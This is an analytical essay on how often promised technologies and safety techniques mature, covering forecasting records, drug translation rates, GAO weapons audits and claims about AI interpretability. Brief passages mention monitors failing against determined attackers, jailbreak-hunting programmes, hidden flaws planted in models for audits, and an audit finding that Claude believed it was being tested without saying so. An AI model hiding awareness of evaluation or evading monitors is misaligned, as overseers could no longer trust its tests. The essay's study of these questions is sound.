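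Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little reason to be accurate. Even for the most prominent forecasting exercises, nobody connected with the original work seems to have gone back to check the results. Many people who declare a safety technique mature also have little reason to be accurate, because they get attention immediately and their claims may never be checked.

The record may also overrepresent forecasts whose outcomes are easy to recall or check. Muehlhauser complains that people usually argue about long-range forecasting from anecdotes, choosing famous successes or failures to suit their case. Even a systematic study can have a milder version of this bias if some kinds of forecast are harder to check. Mullins's team judged 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could determine the outcomes of only 435. If every unchecked forecast had failed, the success rate would drop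 to 20%, and if every one had succeeded, it would rise to 63%. Neither extreme is plausible, but for technologies the true rate is probably below the published one, because abandoned projects often leave much less evidence than successful products, which generate sales figures and news reports.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts with stated probabilities that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation. This is encouraging for expert judgement over long periods, but the researchers deliberately chose variables that change slowly, and AI changes faster.

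### Recent AI forecasts were too cautious

Over the past two years, forecasters of AI capabilities have mostly underestimated progress, the opposite of Kahn and Wiener's error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a recurring survey. Its participants include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*).

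Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026.

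The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof, about 28 years before the median date.

These misses are not fully independent. If models improve faster than expected, they will beat forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all at once, so ten missed forecasts may reflect one mistake. Todd blames part of the error on uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. But he says most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

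Not every group underestimated benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 62% and models reached 82%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes what appears to be the same survey, which drew 421 respondents around the end of 2024. Forecasting only a year ahead probably helped them.

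Company leaders were the main exception to the pattern of caution. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and says readers should have expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. The most prominent individual predictions look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks them, had settled five by August 2026, and only one had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish a rate. But people who announce that a safety technique is nearly ready have more in common with company leaders and prominent forecasters than with anonymous survey respondents, so the caution of the surveys is a poor reason to trust such announcements.

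### From capabilities to safety techniques

None of the studies above scored forecasts about safety techniques. These techniques could also arrive sooner than people expect. They are mostly software, and Albright found that forecasters did best on information technology, as did Kott and Perconti. AI can speed up safety research too, as Anthropic's work with automated researchers suggests. But there are several reasons to expect a different result.

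Capability forecasters had good trends to extend, such as years of benchmark scores and revenue figures, and Todd's errors came largely from doubting that a visible trend would continue. Safety researchers have few comparable records. To forecast when a scan will be good enough to clear a model for release, they would need to know what share of serious hidden flaws such scans had caught each year in the newest models. The scores they do have may not measure the right thing, as the tests on partly random SAEs showed. Without a trend to extend, forecasts about interpretability may be more like those about hibernation than those about business computers.

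Mathematics and safety monitoring also have different standards for success. A team of AI agents can fail at a mathematics problem thousands of times and still solve it, because it needs only one correct proof, which a computer can check. A safety monitor has to work nearly every time, including against people trying to defeat it. A score of 94% is excellent on FrontierMath, but a monitor that catches 94% of attacks misses about one in 17, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

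When capabilities advance faster than forecast, a safety technique can be ready later than it is needed. Suppose that in August 2025 a laboratory had used Todd's forecast to decide when it would need a monitor for models that could score about 95% on FrontierMath. It would have planned to finish the monitor by about 2030, but such models arrived in September 2026. Its engineers could have met every deadline and still finished more than three years too late.

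AI assistance might make up some of that time, but probably not equally for every technique. Automated researchers can make rapid progress when they can easily tell whether an idea worked, as they can with a proof or a benchmark. But for a tool meant to find flaws nobody has thought of, researchers still have to invent a trustworthy test.

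## Medical discoveries and weapons programmes followed from promise to use

Medical researchers keep abandoned projects in the count by listing the discoveries that looked promising in a certain period and tracing what happened to each one. A similar check is possible for weapons programmes, because US auditors record how ready a programme's technology was when development began and compare later costs with the first estimate.

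### Promising discoveries from 1979 to 1983

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) identified 101 articles, published in six major basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly stated that the technology studied held new promise for treating or preventing disease. They then searched for randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and checked whether each discovery had reached licensed use.

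| Stage reached by October 2002 | Discoveries | Share of all 101 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article promised a clinical use | 101 | 100% | |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% | 20% |

Most of the discoveries never reached a randomised trial. Even among the 19 that had a favourable trial, only five were later licensed. The numbers at the bottom of the table are small, so chance could have changed them considerably. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 11% for licensing and 0.2% to 5% for extensive use.

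*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) includes a calculation that helps explain why favourable trials so often fail to lead to useful treatments. Suppose that a field tests ten useless treatments for every one that works, and that each small trial has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. Testing 11 treatments would then produce, on average, 0.2 true successes and 0.5 false ones, so only two in seven favourable results would be real. Trials at the time were usually small, with a median of 80 patients.

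Following the 101 discoveries for more than twenty years would probably have changed the outcome for few of them. If nobody had published a human study of a promising technology within 10 to 12 years, researchers were unlikely to test it in people later. Discoveries already in trials by 2002 could still have gained a licence afterwards, so the 5% might have risen a little. AI safety techniques take much less time to test than drugs, so a comparable cut-off for them would presumably come sooner.

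The 101 articles were also early claims that promised a future treatment, while most declarations of maturity assert more than that. The 5% rate is therefore probably too low for a technique that outsiders already use, but it is a closer match for one that has worked only in its inventors' laboratory.

*Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies* (Lalu, Montroy and colleagues, 2020) summarises a second study of this kind, in which Hackam and Redelmeier followed 76 animal studies published in seven leading journals between 1980 and 2000. Of these, 42 (55%) led to clinical trials and eight (about 10%) to an approved treatment. The approval rate is twice that of the 101 discoveries, but Hackam and Redelmeier included only papers with more than 500 citations. Papers often collect that many partly because later work on the idea goes well, so this selection favoured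 ideas that later succeeded.

### From animal tests to approval

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) covered far more treatments in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. They collected 367 therapies for 54 diseases from 122 systematic reviews that compared animal and human research. For each therapy they looked up the first animal study, the first study in people, the first randomised trial and any regulatory approval.

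The best-known figures from Ineichen and colleagues' study cover the 281 therapies whose first animal study was at least ten years old. Half of these had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. Across all 367 therapies, the shares were 45%, 36% and 4%.

We can infer little from the fall about the quality of the newer therapies, because they had less time to advance. Among therapies that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was five years to a human study, seven to a randomised trial and ten to approval. The slowest approval took 34 years. Even a good therapy first tested in animals in 2018 therefore had little chance of approval by 2023.

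Even the 5% is probably a little low, because some of the 281 therapies had only just passed the ten-year mark and could still be approved. If 10% of therapies eventually win approval and half of those approvals take more than ten years, a check at exactly ten years will find only 5%. The median times also leave out therapies still on their way to approval, so the typical wait for those that eventually succeed is probably longer than ten years. The ten-year figure is also very uncertain, since it rests on only 14 approvals.

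There is also a bias in the other direction, which Ineichen and colleagues consider their most important limitation. They found the therapies through reviews about translation from animals to people, and researchers may be more likely to write such reviews in fields where something has already succeeded. Unlike the 101 articles, these therapies were not a complete list from one period.

Approval rates also varied widely between diseases. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for the circulatory system, including stroke, and only 1% of those were approved, compared with 20% of the 15 cancer therapies. If no therapy appears in two categories, about 12 of the 115 therapies outside the circulatory group were approved, or roughly 10%. The overall rate of 5% therefore depends heavily on how much stroke and cardiac arrest research the sample included.

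For 49 of the therapies, the first recorded animal study came after the first study in people.

### How 86% agreement can coexist with 5% approval

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people, which seems hard to reconcile with so few approvals. But the figure is not the chance that a therapy that works in animals will work in people.

For each of 62 therapies with at least five animal studies, the researchers divided the share of clinical studies with a positive result by the share of animal studies with one. If 69% of a therapy's clinical studies and 80% of its animal studies were positive, the ratio would be 0.69 / 0.80, or about 86%. They then pooled these ratios across therapies to get the published figure. It shows that the two kinds of study have positive results at similar rates, which can happen even if the therapy is useless.

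Suppose a drug does nothing, but researchers who know which animals received it tend to see the improvement they hope for. They report a benefit in 80% of their studies. Doctors then run small trials without a control group and report a benefit in 69%. The results agree closely because both groups made the same mistake. A large blinded trial later finds no effect, and regulators never approve the drug.

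Ineichen and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation, and their data fit it. Across the 62 therapies, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials, so positive results became less common as the methods became stricter. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers classified each clinical study by its authors' conclusions, and authors sometimes describe disappointing data too favourably.

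The 86% also excludes many failures. Half of the older therapies were never tried in people, so they have no clinical results to compare.

Approval also requires more than a positive study. A regulator considers side effects and the size of the benefit, and someone has to pay for the large trials. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, notes that therapies can also miss approval because they are unprofitable or hard to manufacture, so the 5% figure doesn't directly measure how often animal tests mislead. This concession carries some weight because Sueur wants to replace animal testing and could have cited the low figure without qualification. A funder who only wants to know whether a treatment will reach patients, though, would still count the commercial failures.

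The lesson about shared mistakes also applies to AI safety. If several benchmarks have the same weakness, a technique that doesn't work can do well on all of them, so good results on several add little evidence beyond a good result on one.

### What counts as success

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the success rate depends on the definition of success. The paper reviews 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of treatments for acute injuries in small animals, mostly rats. About 20% of the studies led to human trials. The treatments in that group included 83 drugs with enough clinical evidence to classify.

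| What happened to the 83 drugs | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First drug of its kind to win approval for the injury tested | 3 | 4% |
| Approval for that injury, with caveats | 4 | 5% |
| Approval for a different condition only | 29 | 35% |
| Approval in a few countries only | 5 | 6% |
| Clear failure in trials | 15 | 18% |
| No approval | 27 | 33% |

A generous count, which includes the first four rows, gives a success rate of 49%, while a strict count gives 4%. The strict count is better for judging whether the animal research predicted anything, because tests on injured rats played no part in the development of many of the drugs approved for other conditions, such as statins.

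Entwistle and colleagues describe 3.6% as the success rate for new therapies tested in animals, and say it is probably an upper bound because journals favour positive studies. But all 83 drugs had already reached human trials, so the chance of success for a drug that has only just worked in rats must be lower still.

Enthusiasm for a therapy poorly predicted whether it would work. For the four therapies whose animal studies most often led to human trials, the definitive trials failed or were inconclusive. One of these therapies was progesterone for traumatic brain injury. Half of its 12 animal studies led to human trials, but two large trials with a total of 2,077 patients found no benefit.

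Approval did not guarantee safety either. Growth hormone, one of the three strict successes, was tested in rodents as a treatment for burns. In a later trial with 532 critically ill adults, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of the others. For another of the three, a bone-growth protein used in spinal surgery, thirteen industry-sponsored trials with 780 patients had reported no adverse events, but independent reviewers later found substantial rates of them.

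Entwistle and colleagues found major safety concerns with six of the seven drugs in the first two rows of the table. That finding deserves some scepticism, because their definition of a major concern was broad. They applied it to pantoprazole, a very widely prescribed stomach-acid drug, partly because of warnings about rare side effects or risks that emerged only after years of use.

### Predicting which discoveries will succeed

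In the study of 101 discoveries, industry involvement was the strongest early predictor of success. Discoveries with an author who worked for a company moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast as the others, with a confidence interval from three to 19. Ioannidis, one of the three researchers, later gave slightly different figures, a tenfold increase for industry authors and a threefold increase for industry funding.

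The study can't show whether companies were good at choosing discoveries or simply had the money to run trials. If companies choose well, their interest in a technique is evidence that it works, but if they only speed up testing, their interest mainly means that an answer will come sooner. The effect also applies only to entry into trials, since five licences are too few to show what predicts a licence.

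Ioannidis describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments, which found that the treatments chosen for human testing had protected animals' brains no better than the others. The people who chose them evidently relied on something other than the size of the effect in animals.

Very strong early results can be a warning. According to Ioannidis, animal studies without randomisation or blinding tend to report larger effects. Sueur cites later work in which effects similarly shrank when researchers tested treatments under more varied and realistic conditions. A funder who ranks proposals by the size of the reported effect may therefore favour careless experiments.

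Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, trained a machine learning model to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would eventually cite a given paper. The model used the paper's topic, how often other papers cited it, and the topics of those papers. With only two years of data after publication, the model's predictions were right 84% of the time.

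That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 18% of the research articles published in 1995 received a clinical citation within 20 years. A program that predicted no clinical citation for every article would be right about 82% of the time but would identify none of the articles that were cited clinically.

The model's F1 score of 0.56 is more informative. It combines precision (the share of flagged papers that do get cited) with recall (the share of cited papers that the model flags):

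F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, both would be 56%, so the model would miss 44% of the successes and 44% of its flags would be wrong. The model is still useful, because in a comparison with expert reviewers who had rated papers for clinical impact, it was right 81% of the time and the reviewers were right 69% of the time.

Scientists' early reaction to a discovery is therefore informative. Citation counts alone are less so, since a paper with 30 to 100 citations had only about an even chance of being cited by a clinical trial or guideline. Within 20 years, trials or guidelines had cited 30% of the papers that focused entirely on humans but only 14% of those with no human focus. A similar sign for an AI safety technique might be that engineers who run deployed systems have begun to build on it.

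However, a citation is much easier to achieve than an approved treatment. Hutchins and colleagues compare a citation to a shot on goal, which often doesn't score. Lalu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had tested empirically whether poor experimental design explains why so few therapies succeed. They planned to compare successful and failed therapies published in three leading journals between 1995 and 2015.

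### What it costs to start too early

The medical studies show how often promises came true, but they can't show the cost of acting on one too soon. Audits of American weapons programmes can show that cost, because each programme begins with a budget and an assessment of its technology that auditors can compare with what happened.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) assessed 52 programmes worth over $850 billion. GAO counted a programme's technology as mature only if every critical part had worked in an operational environment, level 7 on the readiness scale. The Pentagon objected that its own policy required only a relevant environment, one level lower, so GAO ran the comparison under both standards.

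| Technology when development began | Share of programmes | Average growth in development cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mature by GAO's standard | 10% | 4.8% |
| Immature by GAO's standard | 90% | 34.9% |
| Mature by the Pentagon's standard | 23% | 18.8% |
| Immature by the Pentagon's standard | 77% | 34.6% |

Programmes with immature technology by GAO's standard exceeded their original development budgets by about $300 million more per $1 billion budgeted than the others did. The average cost of each weapon, including its share of development, also rose by nearly 27% in these programmes, compared with less than 1% in the rest.

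In the table, about 13% of programmes met the Pentagon's standard but not GAO's. If the averages weight all programmes equally, costs in this group must have grown by roughly 30% to 37%, about as much as in programmes whose technology met neither standard. Using a technology that had worked in realistic tests, but not yet in operation, seems to have given almost no protection against overruns. This suggests that funders should be wary of a safety technique that has passed all its tests but has not yet been used in practice.

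Cost overruns usually became visible late. In 29 programmes that finished development, costs grew by 28.3% in total. Only 8.5 percentage points of that growth came before the main design review, which usually falls about halfway through. A programme that is on budget at the halfway point may therefore still go over budget later.

The costs of one missile-warning satellite programme rose partly because some of its technology and design matured late. The Air Force first planned to buy five satellites for about $816 million each. By 2006, it planned to buy three for about $3.4 billion each, which brought the total to two and a half times the original amount.

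### Why the comparison is not an experiment

Nobody assigned mature and immature technologies to programmes at random, so GAO's figures can't prove that immaturity caused the extra cost. Programmes that start with mature technology are often upgrades of something that already works. Their managers know the suppliers and have records of past costs, so these programmes would probably stay closer to budget anyway. Ambitious programmes are more likely to need new technology, and also more likely to run into trouble for other reasons, such as changing requirements.

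The mature group also contained only about five programmes, ten per cent of the 52. One more programme with a 40% overrun would have raised the group's average from 4.8% to nearly 11%. The gap would still be large, but the estimate of its exact size is unreliable.

Cost growth is also measured against the first full estimate, so it partly reflects how good that estimate was. If planners had budgeted realistically for the difficulty of unfinished technology, the same programme could have cost just as much and shown no overrun. An overrun also doesn't prove that starting early was a mistake, because a weapon can be worth a higher price, as can a safety technique that is needed urgently.

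GAO's causal explanation is still plausible. While one team is working out whether a component can function, other teams are designing the rest of the system around it, and they must redo their work if the component changes. This would also explain why so much of the overrun appears after the design review.

### Fast-track programmes in 2026

Twenty years later, the Pentagon was still starting programmes before their technology was mature. It has a fast track for weapons that are mature enough to prototype or field within five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology. According to the 2026 GAO audit, some of these programmes started at level 3 or 4, where a technology has worked only in a laboratory. Of eight programmes still on the fast track, seven still have immature technology.

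The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, entered with all its critical technologies at level 7 or above and moved to full-rate production within five years. New engines for the B-52 bomber will take 14 years from the start of the fast-track effort to first operational use. The two programmes illustrate GAO's argument well, but the comparison has the same weakness as the 2006 averages. Mature components were not the F-15EX's only advantage, because it is a new version of a fighter that has flown since the 1970s.

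Part of the problem is that some programmes never had a proper readiness check. Eleven began without naming their critical technologies, the new or risky parts on which the system depends. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle programme named its critical technologies only seven years after it joined the fast track, and several then turned out to be immature. Programmes can't rate technologies they haven't named, so the count of 18 may be too low.

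The Pentagon's rules also leave room for optimistic judgements of maturity, because they say the fast track is for capabilities mature enough to field quickly but don't set a minimum readiness level. Shelby Oakley, a GAO director quoted by Army Times, said that programmes increasingly use the fast track to develop immature technology, and that "this is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster." The Pentagon has agreed to GAO's recommendation that fast-track programmes start only with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately.

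Official delivery dates have been a poor guide to progress as well. GAO examined 32 of the largest conventional programmes, which don't use the fast track. In the past year, two had officially postponed their first operational use by more than 12 months. Eight others had delayed earlier steps, such as operational testing or the decision to begin full production, without changing the final date, which left less time for the same work. When a laboratory repeats that a safety technique is on course for a certain year, it is worth checking whether the tests due before then have happened on time.

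## Public statements about interpretability and what followed

Too few people have made dated, checkable claims about interpretability to allow a base rate to be calculated. But a reader can examine each of the best-known claims for what the speaker promised, what the speaker stood to gain, and the claim's status as of December 2026.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

In 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA began a four-year programme on explainable AI. Its research teams had to build systems that could explain their decisions while staying accurate, so that users would know when to trust them. DARPA had a budget to justify and the teams wanted funding, so both had reasons to sound confident. But the teams also had to test their explanations on people, which gave the programme a fairly clear standard of success.

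Many of the systems classified images, and a typical explanation was a heat map of the parts of a picture that most influenced the decision. David Gunning, who had set up the programme, published a retrospective with colleagues in 2021. They reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that the effect on people's work was less consistent. Explanations helped mainly when a task was hard enough for someone to need advice, and a complicated explanation could make performance worse by giving the user more to think about. They also found no single method that suited every user and every task.

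The programme therefore succeeded only in part. It produced software and better ways to test explanations, but no general way to find out why a neural network made a decision. Gunning and colleagues were judging their own work, so their account of its limits is more credible than their account of its benefits. They also distinguished between people liking an explanation and performing better with it. The same distinction applies to later interpretability research, which often relied on people's ratings of how easy something was to interpret.

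### What Anthropic claimed for sparse autoencoders

In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they applied an SAE to a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons. The SAE split the neurons' activity into more than 4,000 features, and a blinded rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The evidence for this was good. But Anthropic's announcement of the paper added that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. This implied that researchers already had roughly the right method and mostly needed to scale it up.

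In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) up to Claude 3 Sonnet and finding features for such things as deception and security flaws in computer code. The team cautioned that they had found only a small subset of the model's concepts. For example, Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. They wrote that finding all the concepts with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model had. They also did not yet know how the model used the concepts, and had not yet shown that the safety-related features could make a model safer.

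Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features, but he seems to have included "dead" features, which never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest SAE had room for 34 million features, and about 65% of them were dead. Without those, the total is about 12 million.

The claim about engineering and science now looks half right. Engineering was enough to get SAEs working on a commercial model within eight months. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, ran into a scientific problem. Its researchers could measure how accurately an SAE reconstructed a model's activity, but they did not know how much accuracy they needed or what a small improvement would make possible, as they explain in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. They had also predicted that detectors built from SAE features would handle unfamiliar data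 better than ordinary probes, which turned out to be largely false.

### Casper's predictions

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had long argued that interpretability researchers chose tasks too easy to matter for safety. Shortly before the May 2024 paper came out, he published probabilities for ten things it might contain, then scored his predictions after its release.

| What the paper might contain | Casper's probability | Casper's verdict |
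|---|---|---|
| Features that look sensible on inspection | 99% | Yes |
| Edits that change behaviour in convenient examples | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| Using SAEs to fine-tune a model better than standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| Stripping out abilities that a model doesn't need | 20% | No |
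| Detecting anomalies without further training | 15% | No |
| Making a model more robust by training it while disturbing its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new flaw that the training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Editing a model by hand in arbitrary ways | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it did not do, where *p* is the probability in the table. This is the same as subtracting the sum of the probabilities from the number of successes:

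score = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper concluded that the paper fell short of expectations and worried that Anthropic's interpretability work might do more for the company's image than for practical safety.

The score gives little support to that worry. Casper's probabilities implied between three and four successes, and there were three. If the ten outcomes were independent, the total would typically vary by about one in either direction, and there was a one-in-three chance that all seven harder items would fail. The outcomes were probably not independent, since a method good enough for one of these tasks is more likely to be good enough for another, and this makes seven failures together even less surprising.

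The paper achieved all of the demonstrations but none of the practical tasks, most of which would have required beating or replacing an existing method. This pattern is more informative than the total, and it supports Casper's broader complaint about the field. However, Anthropic's team had set out to learn whether SAEs work on a large model, so the lack of practical tasks doesn't show that it tried them and failed. Casper also both made and judged the forecasts, and had to decide, for example, that the safety-related features counted as a demonstration but not as a fix.

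### Amodei's two dates

In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) publicly set out a long list of problems that researchers still had to solve before the field could deliver many of its benefits. Contributors included Casper, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

Three months later, Amodei published his more hopeful essay. Anthropic had just learned to trace some of the steps between a question and an answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model's feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. These results made Amodei feel that "we are on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He wrote that researchers had found only a small number of these chains of features, called circuits,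 by hand and that a model probably contains millions. He called the remaining task Herculean and acknowledged a gap "from abstract theory to practical value".

The essay makes two dated statements that are easy to confuse. Anthropic's goal is to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself bets that, if the field stays on its current trajectory, an "MRI for AI" that works even on very advanced AI will arrive within five to ten years, between April 2030 and April 2035.

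Amodei's 2027 goal is consistent with his forecast of a later date for the "MRI for AI", because a laboratory can aim for a date it will probably miss. The goal is also somewhat easier, since a tool that detects most problems in current models might still fail on a very advanced one. But anyone who quotes 2027 as his prediction for the "MRI for AI" is giving a date more than two years earlier than he forecast.

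The deadline of "by 2027" could mean the start of the year, which as of 5 December 2026 is less than four weeks away, or the end, which is almost 13 months away. Either way, it is too early to call the goal missed.

It would also be hard to say that Amodei's goal had been met, because he did not define "reliably", "most" or "problems". Suppose Anthropic hid ten flaws in its newest model and an outside team used interpretability tools to find eight. With only ten flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 44% to 97%, so the true rate could be below half. If the team found 40 of 50, the interval would be about 66% to 90%. Even then, flaws that people plant on purpose may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

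The outside team would also have to show that the interpretability tools helped find the flaws. If another team could find the same eight flaws by talking to the model, the tools would have added nothing. Amodei adds his own condition in a footnote, comparing interpretability to the hidden test set researchers use to check a model after training. If developers train a model to produce good interpretability results, or check those results too often while adjusting its training, the model may look safe without being safe.

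Anthropic has made progress towards the goal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One language model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from only that description. If the second model succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information. The researchers used the tool when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

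That is the kind of hidden problem Amodei had in mind, but finding some cases doesn't reveal what share of such problems the tool misses. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful sentences. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, warns that the describing model can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods, which reduces this risk for those cases.

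Outside interpretability, Anthropic has set a goal that people can score. In February 2026, it committed to building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the target date was 1 January 2027, the company had "moderate confidence", and a report comparing the two sets of findings would show whether it had met the goal. Anthropic reports that it did so on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, and a single case can't show how often it meets such goals. Still, outsiders know what evidence to ask for, which they don't for the interpretability goal.

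### Is full reverse-engineering still the aim?

While Anthropic worked towards its goal, several of the field's leading researchers changed their minds about the best way forward, and not all in the same direction.

Nanda was a founding figure of mechanistic interpretability. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". Nanda no longer saw a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

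On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues gave a fuller and more qualified account in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. They were disappointed by how little they and others had achieved by trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. SAEs still reconstructed activations with substantial errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks also partly compensate when a researcher disables one component, which makes it hard to tell what that component did. And models had begun to use long chains of reasoning and outside tools, which gave researchers much more to explain.

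The team therefore gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It now picks a concrete task that stands in for a safety problem, tries the simplest methods first and develops a new one only if those fail. But Nanda and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out complete reverse-engineering succeeding, and called it "one bet among several". They stopped prioritising SAEs because the results did not justify the amount of research on them, but still considered SAEs useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

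This statement deserves more weight than most because the team admitted "significant tactical errors" in work that had helped build its reputation. But the researchers were also recruiting others to their new strategy, which gave them some reason to make the old one look bad. Their standard of success is clear enough to check. Several of them later reported that their misuse probes were running in Gemini, the kind of practical result they had called for.

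Some readers thought the change was a mistake. In a comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how people would use their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps. A long-standing sceptic of the field thanked Nanda for publicly changing course, since "most people pivot quietly", but called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

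*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a more specific objection. Interpretability tools take substantial resources to build and run, and under the new approach they must compete with methods that treat the model as a black box and need fewer resources. Research then survives if it outperforms the alternatives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. That is a good way to choose research for someone who wants a working monitor, but the objection is stronger for a funder who hopes that basic research will prove useful later. Nanda and colleagues partly answer it by pointing out that the test can measure understanding, for example by having researchers find a goal that another team has hidden in a model.

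#### The case for going back to neurons

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has become more optimistic about reverse-engineering neural networks. The usual argument for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that researchers need to untangle the unrelated concepts that share each neuron. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, misread the evidence for this tangle. In an early image model, researchers could interpret almost none of the last layer's neurons. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

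Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, applied the idea to a language model with 35 billion parameters. For each text, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's average prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers can usually ignore most of the activity. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

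That last result is less impressive than it may seem, because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado and someone describes it as responding to American places. Most random passages mention no American place, so the vague description would still do well. It would do much worse if the comparison passages were about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also set a harder test, in which a model used the description to imitate the neuron's behaviour word by word. When the neuron was strongly active, the imitation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off.

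Goodfire had a lot to gain from these claims. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, so it isn't a declaration of maturity.

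Outsiders have already begun to test it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined whether individual neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so they had no obvious stake in Goodfire's success, and they published it within two weeks of Tigges and colleagues' paper. If full reverse-engineering does recover, quick outside checks like this one will be much better evidence of it than the original essay.

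#### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from the long-term attempt to understand models completely. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. The team still does basic science, but some of it now describes a model's thinking at a higher level than individual components.

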